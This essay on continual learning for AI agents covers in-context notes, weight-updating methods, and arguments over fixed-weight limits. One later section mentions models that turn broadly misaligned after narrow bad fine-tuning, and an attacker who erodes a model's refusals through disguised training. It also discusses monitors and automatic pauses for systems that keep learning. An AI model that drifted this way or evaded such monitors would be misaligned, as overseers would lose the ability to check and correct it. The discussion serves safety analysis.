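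Events since then mostly support Greenblatt on ordinary paid tasks. Scores on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between two versions of Claude Fable, without any learning on the job. But this doesn't refute Patel, who complained that a model is no better at its hundredth transcript than at its first. A model that starts at eight out of ten is more useful to an employer than one that starts at five, and the employer may stop caring whether it improves. Whether a better start is enough depends on how much of the job is specific to the employer.

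### Agents at work inside OpenAI

AI companies are themselves large users of agents, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, measures how its own researchers use them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates for tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
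|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

This is valuable evidence because it comes from real, messy work, but the figures are less exact than they look. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, explains that an AI agent judged whether each task succeeded, and that the company left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. In the September figures, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

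The doubling of the agents' success rate could be due to stronger models rather than experience accumulated at OpenAI since March. The company released GPT-5.4 in March, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-6 Astra in September, so its researchers' agents had stronger models to run on as the year went by. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also found rapid improvement at abilities that matter for AI research when they tested public models, which had no history of working at OpenAI, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

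Researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that its figures don't isolate changes in the agents' ability for this reason. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's success rates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated one monitoring job for every four coding jobs, agents would succeed 36% of the time. With two monitoring jobs for every three coding jobs, the success rate would be 47%, even if the agents hadn't improved at either task.

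The median researcher's daily AI spending also rose, from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at list prices. Part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models, and part from more agents working at once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents together ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day.

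OpenAI's figures don't divide the rise among these causes, so the share that came from accumulated experience is unknown. New models are the most likely main cause, since several came out during those months and independent tests found that models had improved. OpenAI could measure the effects of training and experience by running both the March and October models on a sample of October's tasks, with and without the notes and instructions its teams have written since March. The difference between the models would show how much training had added, and the difference between the runs with and without notes would show how much experience had added.

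Some of the agents' success depends on knowledge that isn't on the public internet. Staff told OpenAI that agents were excellent at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems. Several teams held regular sessions to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. An agent can learn much of what it needs for this work by reading the code and documentation when a problem arises. If it can solve a new problem quickly this way, it doesn't have to remember earlier ones, which may be why the lack of lasting memory causes less trouble in software than it did for Patel.

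The agents were weaker where there was less to look up. According to The Rundown AI, researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a harder trial earlier in the year, described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents tried to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both answers. A success rate on delegated tasks doesn't cover work like this, because researchers tend to delegate what they expect an agent to manage.

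### Weeks on the same job

Agents outside AI companies are also taking on longer work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analyzed how people use Codex. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen almost tenfold since the start of 2026. In addition, 26.6% of users had adopted skills, which are saved instructions for complex workflows. A skill is a kind of note, so many people already have somewhere to put what an agent learns. But the adoption rate doesn't show whether their agents work better in the eighth week than in the first.

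Patel described one agent doing the same job for weeks, which neither these usage data nor OpenAI's success rates cover. EdgeBench comes closer because it tests a single agent on a single problem, but its runs last a day or, at the longest, three days.

A field study would have to keep the model fixed, since the effect of an upgrade would be hard to separate from that of experience, and compare the agent with a fresh copy. Suppose an agent at a help desk resolves 60% of requests in its first week and 80% in its eighth. If a fresh copy resolves 60% of the eighth week's requests, experience added 20 percentage points. If the fresh copy resolves 75%, experience added only 5 points, and the other 15 came from easier requests.

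## Training a model's weights after release

The agents in these experiments learned, if at all, without any change to their weights. The alternative is to keep training the model on what happens while it works, but the leading products don't appear to do this yet. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a blog post from October 27, 2026, describes language models as "largely static" once developers deploy them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum essay, states that no frontier model can learn in its weights from use. The memory features that Anthropic and OpenAI describe store text for the model to read. A business can pay to fine-tune some models, which means training them further on its own examples, and a developer can train its next release partly on past conversations. But someone has to start each of those training runs.

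### Why new training erases old skills

Training changes the weights to reduce the error on the current examples. A model with only two weights is enough to show how this can destroy an old skill. Its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. In task A both inputs are 1 and the right output is 2, so the weights (1, 1) solve it. In task B the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right output is 0, but the model outputs 1. A standard training step changes each weight in proportion to its input:

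wᵢ ← wᵢ + η (target − output) xᵢ

Here η is the step size. On task B the second input is 0, so w₂ can't change, and w₁ falls until it reaches 0. With weights (0, 1), the model solves task B but outputs 1 on task A instead of 2, a small example of catastrophic forgetting.

The model had room for both tasks, because the weights (0, 2) solve both. Training on B alone can't find them, since it never changes w₂. If the developer rehearses task A by mixing its example back in, training does find them. In this table, each step is just large enough to correct the error on one example:

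| Training example | Weights afterwards | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| A | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 |
| A | (0.25, 1.75) | 2 | 0.25 |
| B | (0, 1.75) | 1.75 | 0 |

Each round halves the remaining error, so the weights approach (0, 2).

A language model has billions of weights and much more room, but its skills share weights too. Rehearsal also works on large models, but Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that the amount of old material to rehearse keeps growing as the model gains experience. Developers also train a model in several rounds, for example first on general text and then on following instructions, and rehearsal has to preserve the results of every round. Researchers have therefore looked for ways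 to train a model on new material without repeating all the old material.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Fine-tuning usually trains a model to reproduce an expert's answers word for word, which can move its weights further than the new skill requires. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, instead train the model on answers it writes itself, with the same model acting as both student and teacher:

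1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the question together with an expert's answer to it. At each point in the student's answer, the teacher calculates how likely each possible next token is.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

For a question x and an expert's answer c, the basic version reduces the average of

log π(y|x) − log π(y|x, c)

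over the student's answers y, where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer. If the student gives some answer a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the difference is log 4, or about 1.4, and training makes that answer less likely.

The method depends on the model learning well from its context. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, solved 42% of the problems without the expert's answer and 100% with it. In a sample of 50 of the teacher's answers, the reasoning was valid every time, so the teacher wasn't just copying.

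Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on three skills in turn: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. The model kept the earlier skills while learning the later ones when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning its performance on each skill dropped once training moved on to the next.

They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training ended, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. Some questions were directly about the facts, and others were indirect, such as which countries needed international aid in 2025.

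| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles themselves | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Fixed weights, with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation did almost as well as putting the right article in context. The last row assumes a search that always finds the right article, which real searches don't always do. But the researchers needed a search only because the articles didn't fit in this model's context window, and the articles would easily fit in a window of a million tokens.

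The method may work better on larger models. On the science questions, self-distillation scored below ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points above it with 7 billion weights and seven points above it with 14 billion. This is probably because larger models make better use of the expert's answer, though the same ability probably helps them make better use of notes too. Training took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and the model still lost a little of its general ability. After training, it also sometimes started an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

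An agent at work is more likely to receive an error message than an expert's answer. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant of self-distillation in which the teacher model is given such feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), this variant balanced learning and forgetting better on a programming task than GRPO, a common method for training models by reward.

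### Changing only a few weights

Training on task B made the output on task A wrong because both tasks depend on w₁. Suppose the model had a third weight whose input is 1 in task B and 0 in task A. Setting that weight to −1 would bring the output on B to 1 − 1 = 0 without changing the output on A.

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, use the same idea on a larger scale. They give a model a memory layer, a table of a million slots that each hold trainable numbers. The model looks up only a few of the slots for each token. When it learns a new fact, training changes only the slots that this fact uses heavily and that ordinary text seldom uses. The score for choosing a slot is

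(uses of this slot / uses of all slots) × log((N + 1)/(n + 1))

The first factor counts how often the model uses the slot while reading the new fact. In the second factor, N is the number of batches in a comparison sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. The second factor is 0.001 for a slot used in 999 batches and 4.6 for a slot used in nine. Training therefore does not change the slots that the model needs for general purposes such as grammar.

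Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, changing at most 500 slots at a time. It learned the facts at least as well as models that received ordinary training. Its score on a different set of factual questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when training could change all the weights and 71% when it changed only a small add-on. These scores were low before the training, at only about 0.14 out of 1 for the ordinary model. In a longer series, the model learned from 1,824 passages from Wikipedia articles, one at a time. It answered questions about them as well as models that received ordinary training, and it forgot much less.

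The researchers didn't compare their method with looking the facts up, which they acknowledge is the natural solution. They have higher hopes for skills such as programming, where it is harder to know what to look up, but they didn't test any skills. The method also seemed to require a model with a memory layer built in from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding such layers to finished models, which then learned new facts with little forgetting.

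### Models that write their own training material

Training a model directly on a short text teaches it little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5 7B questions about passages it couldn't see while answering. It answered 32.7% correctly before being trained on the relevant passage and 33.5% afterward.

The model's score rose to 39.7% when it first wrote out what followed from the passage and then trained on that as well. For example, from "the shop opened in 1987 and moved to Leeds ten years later" it might write "the shop moved to Leeds in 1997". The researchers then had the model write several versions, trained a separate copy on each, and rewarded the version whose copy answered best. After two rounds of this, the model scored 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% it reached with training material written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

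The model could easily understand the passages when it had them in context, so showing it the passage would almost certainly have beaten 47.0%. When the passages arrived one after another, the model also gradually forgot the earlier ones. The rewards are hard to reproduce at work too, because they depend on having questions with known answers for every passage. Testing each version took 30 to 45 seconds even for this small model.

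Changing the weights did clearly work better than giving examples in context on a set of visual puzzles. A model with 1 billion weights solved none of the puzzles from examples in its context, but succeeded in 72.5% of attempts after learning to choose its own training settings. However, there were only eight test puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had selected ones that the model could solve with the right training. The model may therefore have failed without training mainly because such a small model is poor at learning from examples in context.

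### Training while reading

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, update the weights while the model reads. Their model has 3 billion weights and can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a training step on predicting the text it has just read:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the 1,000 tokens)

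The gradient is the direction in which the prediction error rises fastest, so each update moves the weights the opposite way. A text of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. The researchers had trained the starting weights so that the model would predict well after such updates. The updates change only part of the last quarter of the network, to protect older knowledge.

Given 128,000 tokens, the model predicted the text slightly better on average than an ordinary model that kept everything in context, and it ran 2.7 times as fast. Most of its advantage in prediction came from early in the text, and by the end the two models predicted almost equally well. It found a number hidden in the text 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary model.

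That 6% is about what one would expect if the updates had stored nothing about the number. If the hiding place is random, the number lies within the last 8,000 tokens in

8,000 / 128,000 = 6.25%

of cases. The same calculation gives 25% for a text of 32,000 tokens, and the model scored 24%. The updates evidently kept something that helps with predicting the text but lost exact details. This might be a good way for an agent to absorb how a company writes its reports, but it would be a bad way to remember order numbers. Each new text also starts from the same initial weights, so the method doesn't build up experience from one job to the next.

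### Google's sleep framework

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, describe the research behind Google's blog post. Their model has several blocks of weights that change at different speeds. Before a fast block changes, a "sleep" phase transfers what it has learned to a slower one:

1. The system calculates the next update to the fast block but doesn't apply it yet.
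2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block. It trains only these, so that the model will still answer after the update as it did before.
3. It applies the update and clears the fast block's temporary weights for reuse.

The slower block keeps its old knowledge during this transfer because its existing weights stay frozen. The block does need more weights after each sleep, but a developer can reserve space for them in advance.

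In a second phase, called dreaming, the model writes its own training examples and learns to write ones that improve it, much as in Zweiger and colleagues' method. Google's dreaming changes the weights, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI use the word for reorganizing memories stored as text.

Behrouz and colleagues taught a model to translate two languages it had not seen in training, Manchu and Kalamang. When the model learned them one after the other, in-context learning lost most of its gains, while a version with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Consolidation also beat in-context learning on all three datasets tested for sorting texts into categories as new categories were added in stages. On the passage questions, the full system scored 48.9%, compared with 46.7% for Zweiger and colleagues' method in the same test. Without dreaming,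 the system scored 35.7%, so most of the improvement on these questions came from the self-written examples.

The translation result is the best evidence here that changing the weights can preserve a skill that in-context learning loses. But the study used a series of only two languages and models with at most 8 billion weights. A frontier model with a much larger context window might easily keep both languages in context.

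### Staying able to learn

A network can become worse at learning even if it forgets nothing. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks trained with standard methods on long series of tasks gradually learned new tasks less well, until they did no better than a very simple network.

One way this can happen involves a unit whose output is

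max(0, w·x)

with an input x that is always positive. If training pushes w down to −1, the output is 0 for every input. A slightly different w would also give 0, so training gets no information about which way to move it, and the unit stops learning.

The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, combines ordinary training with regularly resetting selected units to new starting values. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), tested networks on thousands of image recognition tasks in sequence. The result shows why testing a method on three skills or two languages is not enough to establish that it would work for years. The networks were far smaller and simpler than language models, though, so the result doesn't show that a frontier model would lose its ability to learn.

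### How the methods compare

| Method | Models tested | Longest series | Compared with the same material in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from own answers | 3 to 14 billion weights | 3 skills | Slightly worse for facts, no comparison for skills |
| Changing a few memory slots | 1.3 billion | 1,824 passages | No comparison |
| Writing own training material | 1 and 7 billion | A stream of passages, with gradual forgetting | Better on puzzles, no direct comparison for facts |
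| Training while reading | Up to 3 billion | 128 updates within one text | Slightly better prediction, much worse recall |
| Sleep | 1 to 8 billion | Text categories, added in stages | Better on the categories and when learning two languages in turn |
| Continual backpropagation | Image and reward-learning networks | Thousands of tasks | Not applicable |

None of these experiments used a frontier model. Where changing the weights worked better than putting the material in context, the model was small, and small models are relatively poor at learning from context. For plain facts, the results in the table give developers little reason to prefer training over a good search. The case for training is stronger for skills that are hard to write down, but none of these studies compared training a strong model on months of work with giving it good notes on the same work.

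### Costs, privacy and bad lessons

A developer selling such a system would first have to decide whether customers share the updated weights. If they do, a model trained on one shop's supplier prices might reveal them to a competitor. If each customer has separate weights, the prices are safer but the service costs more. A server normally uses one set of weights to answer many customers' requests together, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that separate weights would prevent this.

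Storage is a smaller problem if training changes only an add-on. A model with 500 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so full copies for 10,000 customers would take up 5,000 terabytes. Add-ons with 10 million weights each, at two bytes per weight, would take up 200 gigabytes in total. But an add-on works only with the model it was made for. When a better model comes out, a customer can give it the old notes, but the developer has to train a new add-on.

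The forum essay says the first uses will probably be updates that many people can share, such as recent news, and custom models for large companies. A company that pays an engineer more than $200,000 a year might well pay for a model trained on its code and internal documents.

Information is also harder to delete from weights than from notes. If a customer asks a shop to delete her address, the weights have no separate entry for the shop to remove. In the two-weight model, no one can tell from w₁ = 0 which example produced that value. The surest way to delete the address is to go back to a copy of the model from before it was trained on the address and repeat all the later training without it.

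Bad feedback is just as hard to remove once a model has trained on it, and harmless-looking feedback can have strange effects. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) cites a case in which developers rewarded a model for a "Nerdy" personality and it began to mention goblins more often. In a more serious case, researchers fine-tuned models on one narrow kind of bad behavior, and the models then behaved badly in unrelated situations. Both changes came from deliberate training runs, whose results developers can check before release. They would have far less opportunity to notice such changes in a system that learned from every customer. An attacker could also gradually weaken the model's refusals by disguising the training as a series of innocent chemistry lessons.

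### Testing a system that keeps changing

Developers normally run safety tests on a model before its release and assume the results will still hold afterwards. If 10,000 customers' models each changed every night, repeating the tests would mean 10,000 full evaluations a day. Filters on a model's output only partly solve the problem, because developers adjust them to the released version and they may miss dangers that develop later. Notes cause a milder form of this problem, because they also change how a system behaves.

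Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the whole course of a system's learning. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long simulated deployments, some with ordinary users and some with attackers. At intervals they would pause the learning and measure what each copy could do and how it tended to behave. They would use these records to train a monitor that predicts how a customer's system will change, so the developer could step in early.

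This is a proposal without experiments, and the researchers explain how it could fail. The monitor can only work if similar systems with similar experiences stay similar. Suppose two copies differ by 0.001 on some measure of behavior. If each update halves the difference, it soon disappears. If each update doubles it, after ten updates it is

0.001 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1

and small differences that nobody measured now determine how each copy behaves. A single pair of copies that drift apart is enough to reveal this danger, but no number of well-behaved pairs can rule it out. Some systems may also settle into a bad pattern only after a rare sequence of events that never came up in the simulations.

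The researchers therefore want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to predict. They suggest update rules that shrink small differences, limits on how much experience a system may accumulate, and automatic controls that pause or reverse learning when the monitor can no longer track the system. These safeguards would also restrict what an agent can learn on the job. A system that had to stop learning after a month's experience would lose much of its advantage over one that keeps notes.

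## What would show that the remaining gaps are fundamental

If models with fixed weights can eventually learn everything a job requires, developers could avoid the risks of updating weights on the job. People who doubt that fixed weights are enough often call the gap between models and people "fundamental", but they use the word for three different claims.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
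|---|---|---|
| Today's models fall short | A fair comparison with people on the same task | A current model that matches those people |
| Any model with fixed weights must fall short | A gap that survives larger models, longer contexts and better notes, but closes when the same experience changes the weights; or a proof whose assumptions hold for real systems | One model with fixed weights that matches people |
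| Any language model must fall short, even one that updates its weights | Failure of many ways of updating the weights, where a different kind of system succeeds | One language model that matches people after its weights change |

Each claim implies the one above it, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the one below it. A model that scores 1% where people score 100% is far behind, but the size of the gap doesn't show that it will last. The claim about fixed weights matters most for continual learning, but it is hard to establish because it covers models that nobody has built yet.

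It is harder still to show that a gap is fundamental to all language models. If training on a month of work closed a gap that notes could not, that would be evidence that the limit comes from fixed weights rather than from language models in general. Transformer reports that Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks a human-level learner would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it faces, and absorb the lesson without overwriting old memories. Most experiments with weight updates test only the last of these abilities, because the researchers choose the problem and supply the data.

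### Why developers train skills one by one

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues from how developers spend their money. They pay for practice environments in which models learn, by trial and error, to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train common workplace skills into their models one by one.
2. A learner like a person wouldn't need this, because people pick up new software on the job.
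3. The spending therefore suggests that developers expect their models to remain poor at learning on the job.
4. Most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace, which nobody can train in beforehand.
5. So models won't be able to take over most jobs soon.

Patel illustrates the fourth step with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that developers could easily train a model to do this. Patel replies that it would not be worth building a training program for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and another for that laboratory's next small task.

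The second step is weaker than it looks because teaching a skill once during training can be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools. Similarly, hospitals hire doctors who have been to medical school, even though doctors can learn on the job.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, disputed the third step in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said the practice environments are meant to make models generalize, not to cover every skill. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of literary text and generalized poorly. After developers moved to a broad sample of the web, models could do things they had never practiced, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by roughly estimating the next price. If broad practice also teaches a model how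 to learn, the spending on environments is a way to achieve on-the-job learning, not a sign that developers have given up on it.

A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that many copies could make up for slow learning. If a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, 10,000 copies collecting it at once would learn ten times as fast as a person. The reader concedes that this wouldn't help a model learn to win a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. It wouldn't help much with one laboratory's slides either. And since the copies would pool their experience through further training, the suggestion doesn't show that a model with fixed weights could close the gap.

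Patel's argument is reasonable evidence about what developers expected in 2025, but it supports only the claim about today's models. He claims little more than that himself, since he expects gradual progress and human-level continual learning within another five to ten years. Some models have since learned to improve with practice at unfamiliar games while their weights stayed fixed. His point about skills specific to one workplace still stands. Researchers could test it directly by giving a model and a new technician the same 50 labeled slides from one laboratory and comparing the two.

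### A world too large for a fixed model

Reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed make a more general argument, the "big world hypothesis". As Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarizes it, the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating that approximation. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) adds that a small agent must choose which information to take in, keep and discard.

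Suppose a shop sells 100 umbrellas a day in winter and 20 in summer. A forecaster who must predict the same number every day, such as 60, is always off by 40. One who can change her prediction when sales change is wrong only around the turn of the season, even if she can remember only one number at a time. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes this kind of updating as tracking, and argues that an agent inside a larger world may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution.

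The premises are plausible, but they imply only that something in the system has to change. The forecaster's number could be stored in a notes file as easily as in the weights. The argument establishes a limit on fixed weights only if notes and context can't hold enough of what changes, or if a model can't use them well enough. Notes hold much less than weights, but many workplace lessons are small enough to fit in them.

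Sutton also says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, which is closer to the claim about all language models, but it is hard to see what measurement could produce that figure. He thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". If so, one of the main obstacles to updating a language model's weights would disappear.

### Words without skills

In August 2026, Patel returned to his example of the saxophone students in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He argued that even if an endless line of students each left notes for the next, the notes would never be good enough for a new student to play well on the first try. He thinks the same is true of many workplace skills, and that models that only pass files from session to session therefore can't do whole jobs as well as people.

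One weakness of the analogy is that a context window can hold more than written advice. A harness can also supply complete records of past attempts, with corrections, or the model's own earlier reasoning. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did far better when the harness kept that reasoning than when it kept only the model's notes. So a model may still be able to acquire a skill that is missing from its notes without any change to its weights.

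The students also start with no ability to play, whereas a frontier model has practiced a huge range of tasks during training. For some jobs, the model may be more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band, reads notes about its songs, and can probably play well on the first night. Recognizing one laboratory's macrophages might be more like learning the instrument, if they are easy to recognize after a thousand examples but hard to describe. Patel's argument would be much stronger with a list of office skills that a capable newcomer can't learn from excellent notes and recordings, but that a model can learn by training on the same material.

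### Amodei's case for learning in context

Amodei thinks existing methods may be enough. Training gives a model much broader knowledge than any person has, and in-context learning, which he calls "a little weaker and a little short term", partly substitutes for learning on the job. He points out that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He regards lengthening the context window as an engineering problem, because it requires training models on longer texts and having enough computer memory to run them at that length.

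Amodei's main example is programming, where an engineer may need six months to understand a company's code but a model can read it into its context window. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that this concedes his point that a model can learn from context when the necessary knowledge is available as text. Since they agree about programming, their disagreement is over how many other jobs resemble it.

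Patel's test case was a video editor who had spent six months learning his taste and his audience's. If the useful text and feedback came to 30,000 tokens a day, 125 working days would produce 3.75 million tokens, less than four times what a million-token window can hold. The video itself would take far more tokens. Amodei expected a model to get the information by studying past edits and asking questions, and guessed there was a roughly even chance that it would match such an editor within one to three years.

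Patel also objected that models get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei answered that this can happen when a developer trains a model on shorter texts than it later has to handle. That explanation is plausible, but training on longer texts might not remove the whole problem. Amodei said only that existing methods "may just be enough", and that Anthropic was also working on continual learning. Transformer reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, the leading products still appear to learn from use by storing text rather than by changing their weights, so the prediction holds only if better use of stored text counts as a solution.

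### What the theorems prove

A proof could establish a limit on models that nobody has built, provided its assumptions hold for them. Two existing theorems support opposite conclusions. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt, without any change to its size or weights. Fixed weights alone therefore don't limit what a system can compute. But the theorem doesn't cover every transformer, and the right prompt might be very hard for an agent to discover from experience.

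*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer for which no prompt, however long, produces the right answers to two particular examples, although training some of its weights would. The two theorems are about different transformers, so they don't conflict, and neither shows which of those transformers a frontier model resembles.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, ask what a prompt can do for a model that has learned its training data perfectly. In their example, the model has trained only on flips of coins, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the best such model predicts heads with probability

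(h + 1) / (n + 2)

A prompt can prepare it for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After 100 flips with 20 heads, it predicts 21/102, or about 0.21. But suppose the next coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 20% of the time or one that does so 80% of the time. After a single head, the 80% coin has a probability of 0.8, so the right prediction for the next flip is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

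A prompt with ten heads and ten tails doesn't help. After one more head, the model predicts heads with probability 12/23, or 0.52, because the prompt has made it quite confident that the coin is close to fair. With no prompt, it does well after one head, predicting 0.67, but after ten heads in a row it predicts 0.92 when the right answer is 0.80. In experiments with small networks, the researchers confirmed that prompts could not make the model predict optimally for this pair of coins, but training the weights could.

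Their other limit applies to tasks that require behavior unlike anything the model learned in training. Both limits are real, but a frontier model has been trained on much more than coin flips. If told that "the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time", it can do the calculation above. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as substantially new for a frontier model.

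Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, study how efficiently models learn from examples in context. They trained small GPT-2-style models to predict points on unknown curves and compared them with the best possible learner. The models needed at most 10% more examples than that learner to reach modest accuracy, but about 45% more to reach the highest accuracy they managed. Joo and Klabjan also prove that this inefficiency generally grows with the required accuracy if the model always retains some extra error that more examples don't remove.

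A simple version shows why. Suppose the best learner's error after t examples is 1/√t, and the model's error is always 0.05 higher. To bring its error down to q, the model needs

t = 1 / (q − 0.05)²

To reach an error of 0.5, the best learner needs 4 examples and the model needs 5. To reach 0.1, the best learner needs 100 and the model needs 400. The model's error never falls below 0.05. In the experiments, larger models and longer training texts reduced the extra error but didn't remove the pattern.

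The assumption probably holds for many models that answer directly from examples. It describes a deployed agent less well, because an agent can write a program that fits the curve with a standard statistical method, run it, and report the result. This can remove the extra error without changing the agent's weights. For tasks that no available program can do, such as judging an essay, the theorem may still apply.

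Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, come closest to proving a limit on notes. Suppose a shop has k promotions and a house rule for what happens when a customer combines two of them. There are

N = k(k − 1)/2

possible pairs. If an agent has n of them in its notes, answers those correctly, and gets a share a of the others right, its accuracy is

n/N + (1 − n/N)a

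To reach a target accuracy T, it therefore needs at least

n = N(T − a)/(1 − a)

With 100 promotions there are 4,950 pairs. If the agent gets 60% of new pairs right and the target is 90%, it needs notes on about 3,713 pairs. A system that can learn the rule in its weights might need far fewer examples, because the number depends on the complexity of the rule rather than the number of pairs.

This argument depends on *a* staying at 60% however many examples the agent reads. If the rule is "apply the larger discount first", a capable model may work it out from 20 examples and get nearly every new pair right. Then *a* exceeds the target, and the theorem no longer requires any stored pairs. Xu and colleagues state this condition and say that researchers must measure it for each kind of task, but they offer no experiment with a frontier model. They also say that their claim about performance in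 a given field would be proved wrong if a system with fixed weights consistently matched one with changing weights on new combinations, given the same experience and resources.

They also point out that an agent that loses its notes loses what it learned, however well it performs with them. That matters if the notes might go missing, but it doesn't show that the agent works less well when it has them. The difference between learning stored in notes and learning stored in weights is also less sharp than it sounds. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that, in networks of a certain form, adding text to the context has the same effect on the output as a particular small change to the weights, though the effect lasts only while the text is there.

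Judging by these theorems, a limit would most likely appear on tasks unlike anything in training, tasks that demand very high accuracy, and tasks with rules that a model can't work out from examples. None of the theorems proves that every deployed system with fixed weights must fall short of people.

### Dividing up a gap

Without a proof, researchers have to use experiments to find out what causes a gap. Take an invented game in which the same model plays under three conditions:

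| Player | Score | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Model without experience | 8 | |
| Model with its own notes | 10 | 2 |
| Model with an expert's notes | 16 | 6 |
| Skilled person | 20 | 4 |

The model starts 12 points behind the skilled person. Its own notes recover 2 of those points, and the expert's notes recover another 6 with the same weights, so at most 4 points could be due to a limit on fixed weights. Testing only the model's own notes could have suggested a limit of 10 points.

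The model may lose the 6 points because it writes poor notes, or because it never had the experiences that taught the expert what to write. To find out, the researchers could ask the expert to write notes using only records of the model's own games. If the model then scored 13, better note-writing would account for 3 points, and the expert's wider experience for the other 3.

The last 4 points aren't necessarily fundamental either. The expert may have left something out of the notes, or the model may have misunderstood them. To find out which, the researchers could give the notes to people who have never played. If those people scored 20, the notes would contain everything a person needs, and the problem would lie in how the model uses them. A score of 12 would mean the notes lack something that people get from practice.

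Next, they could train a copy of the model on the expert's notes and recorded games. If it scored 19, changing the weights would have recovered 3 of the 4 points. To make the comparison fair, the fixed-weight version would need the same recordings in its context. If next year's model scored 19 with the notes alone, the limit would have come from this year's model rather than from keeping the weights fixed.

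### Five tests

The same reasoning leads to five tests, which are more convincing together than separately.

| Test | Result that would suggest a limit on fixed weights | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
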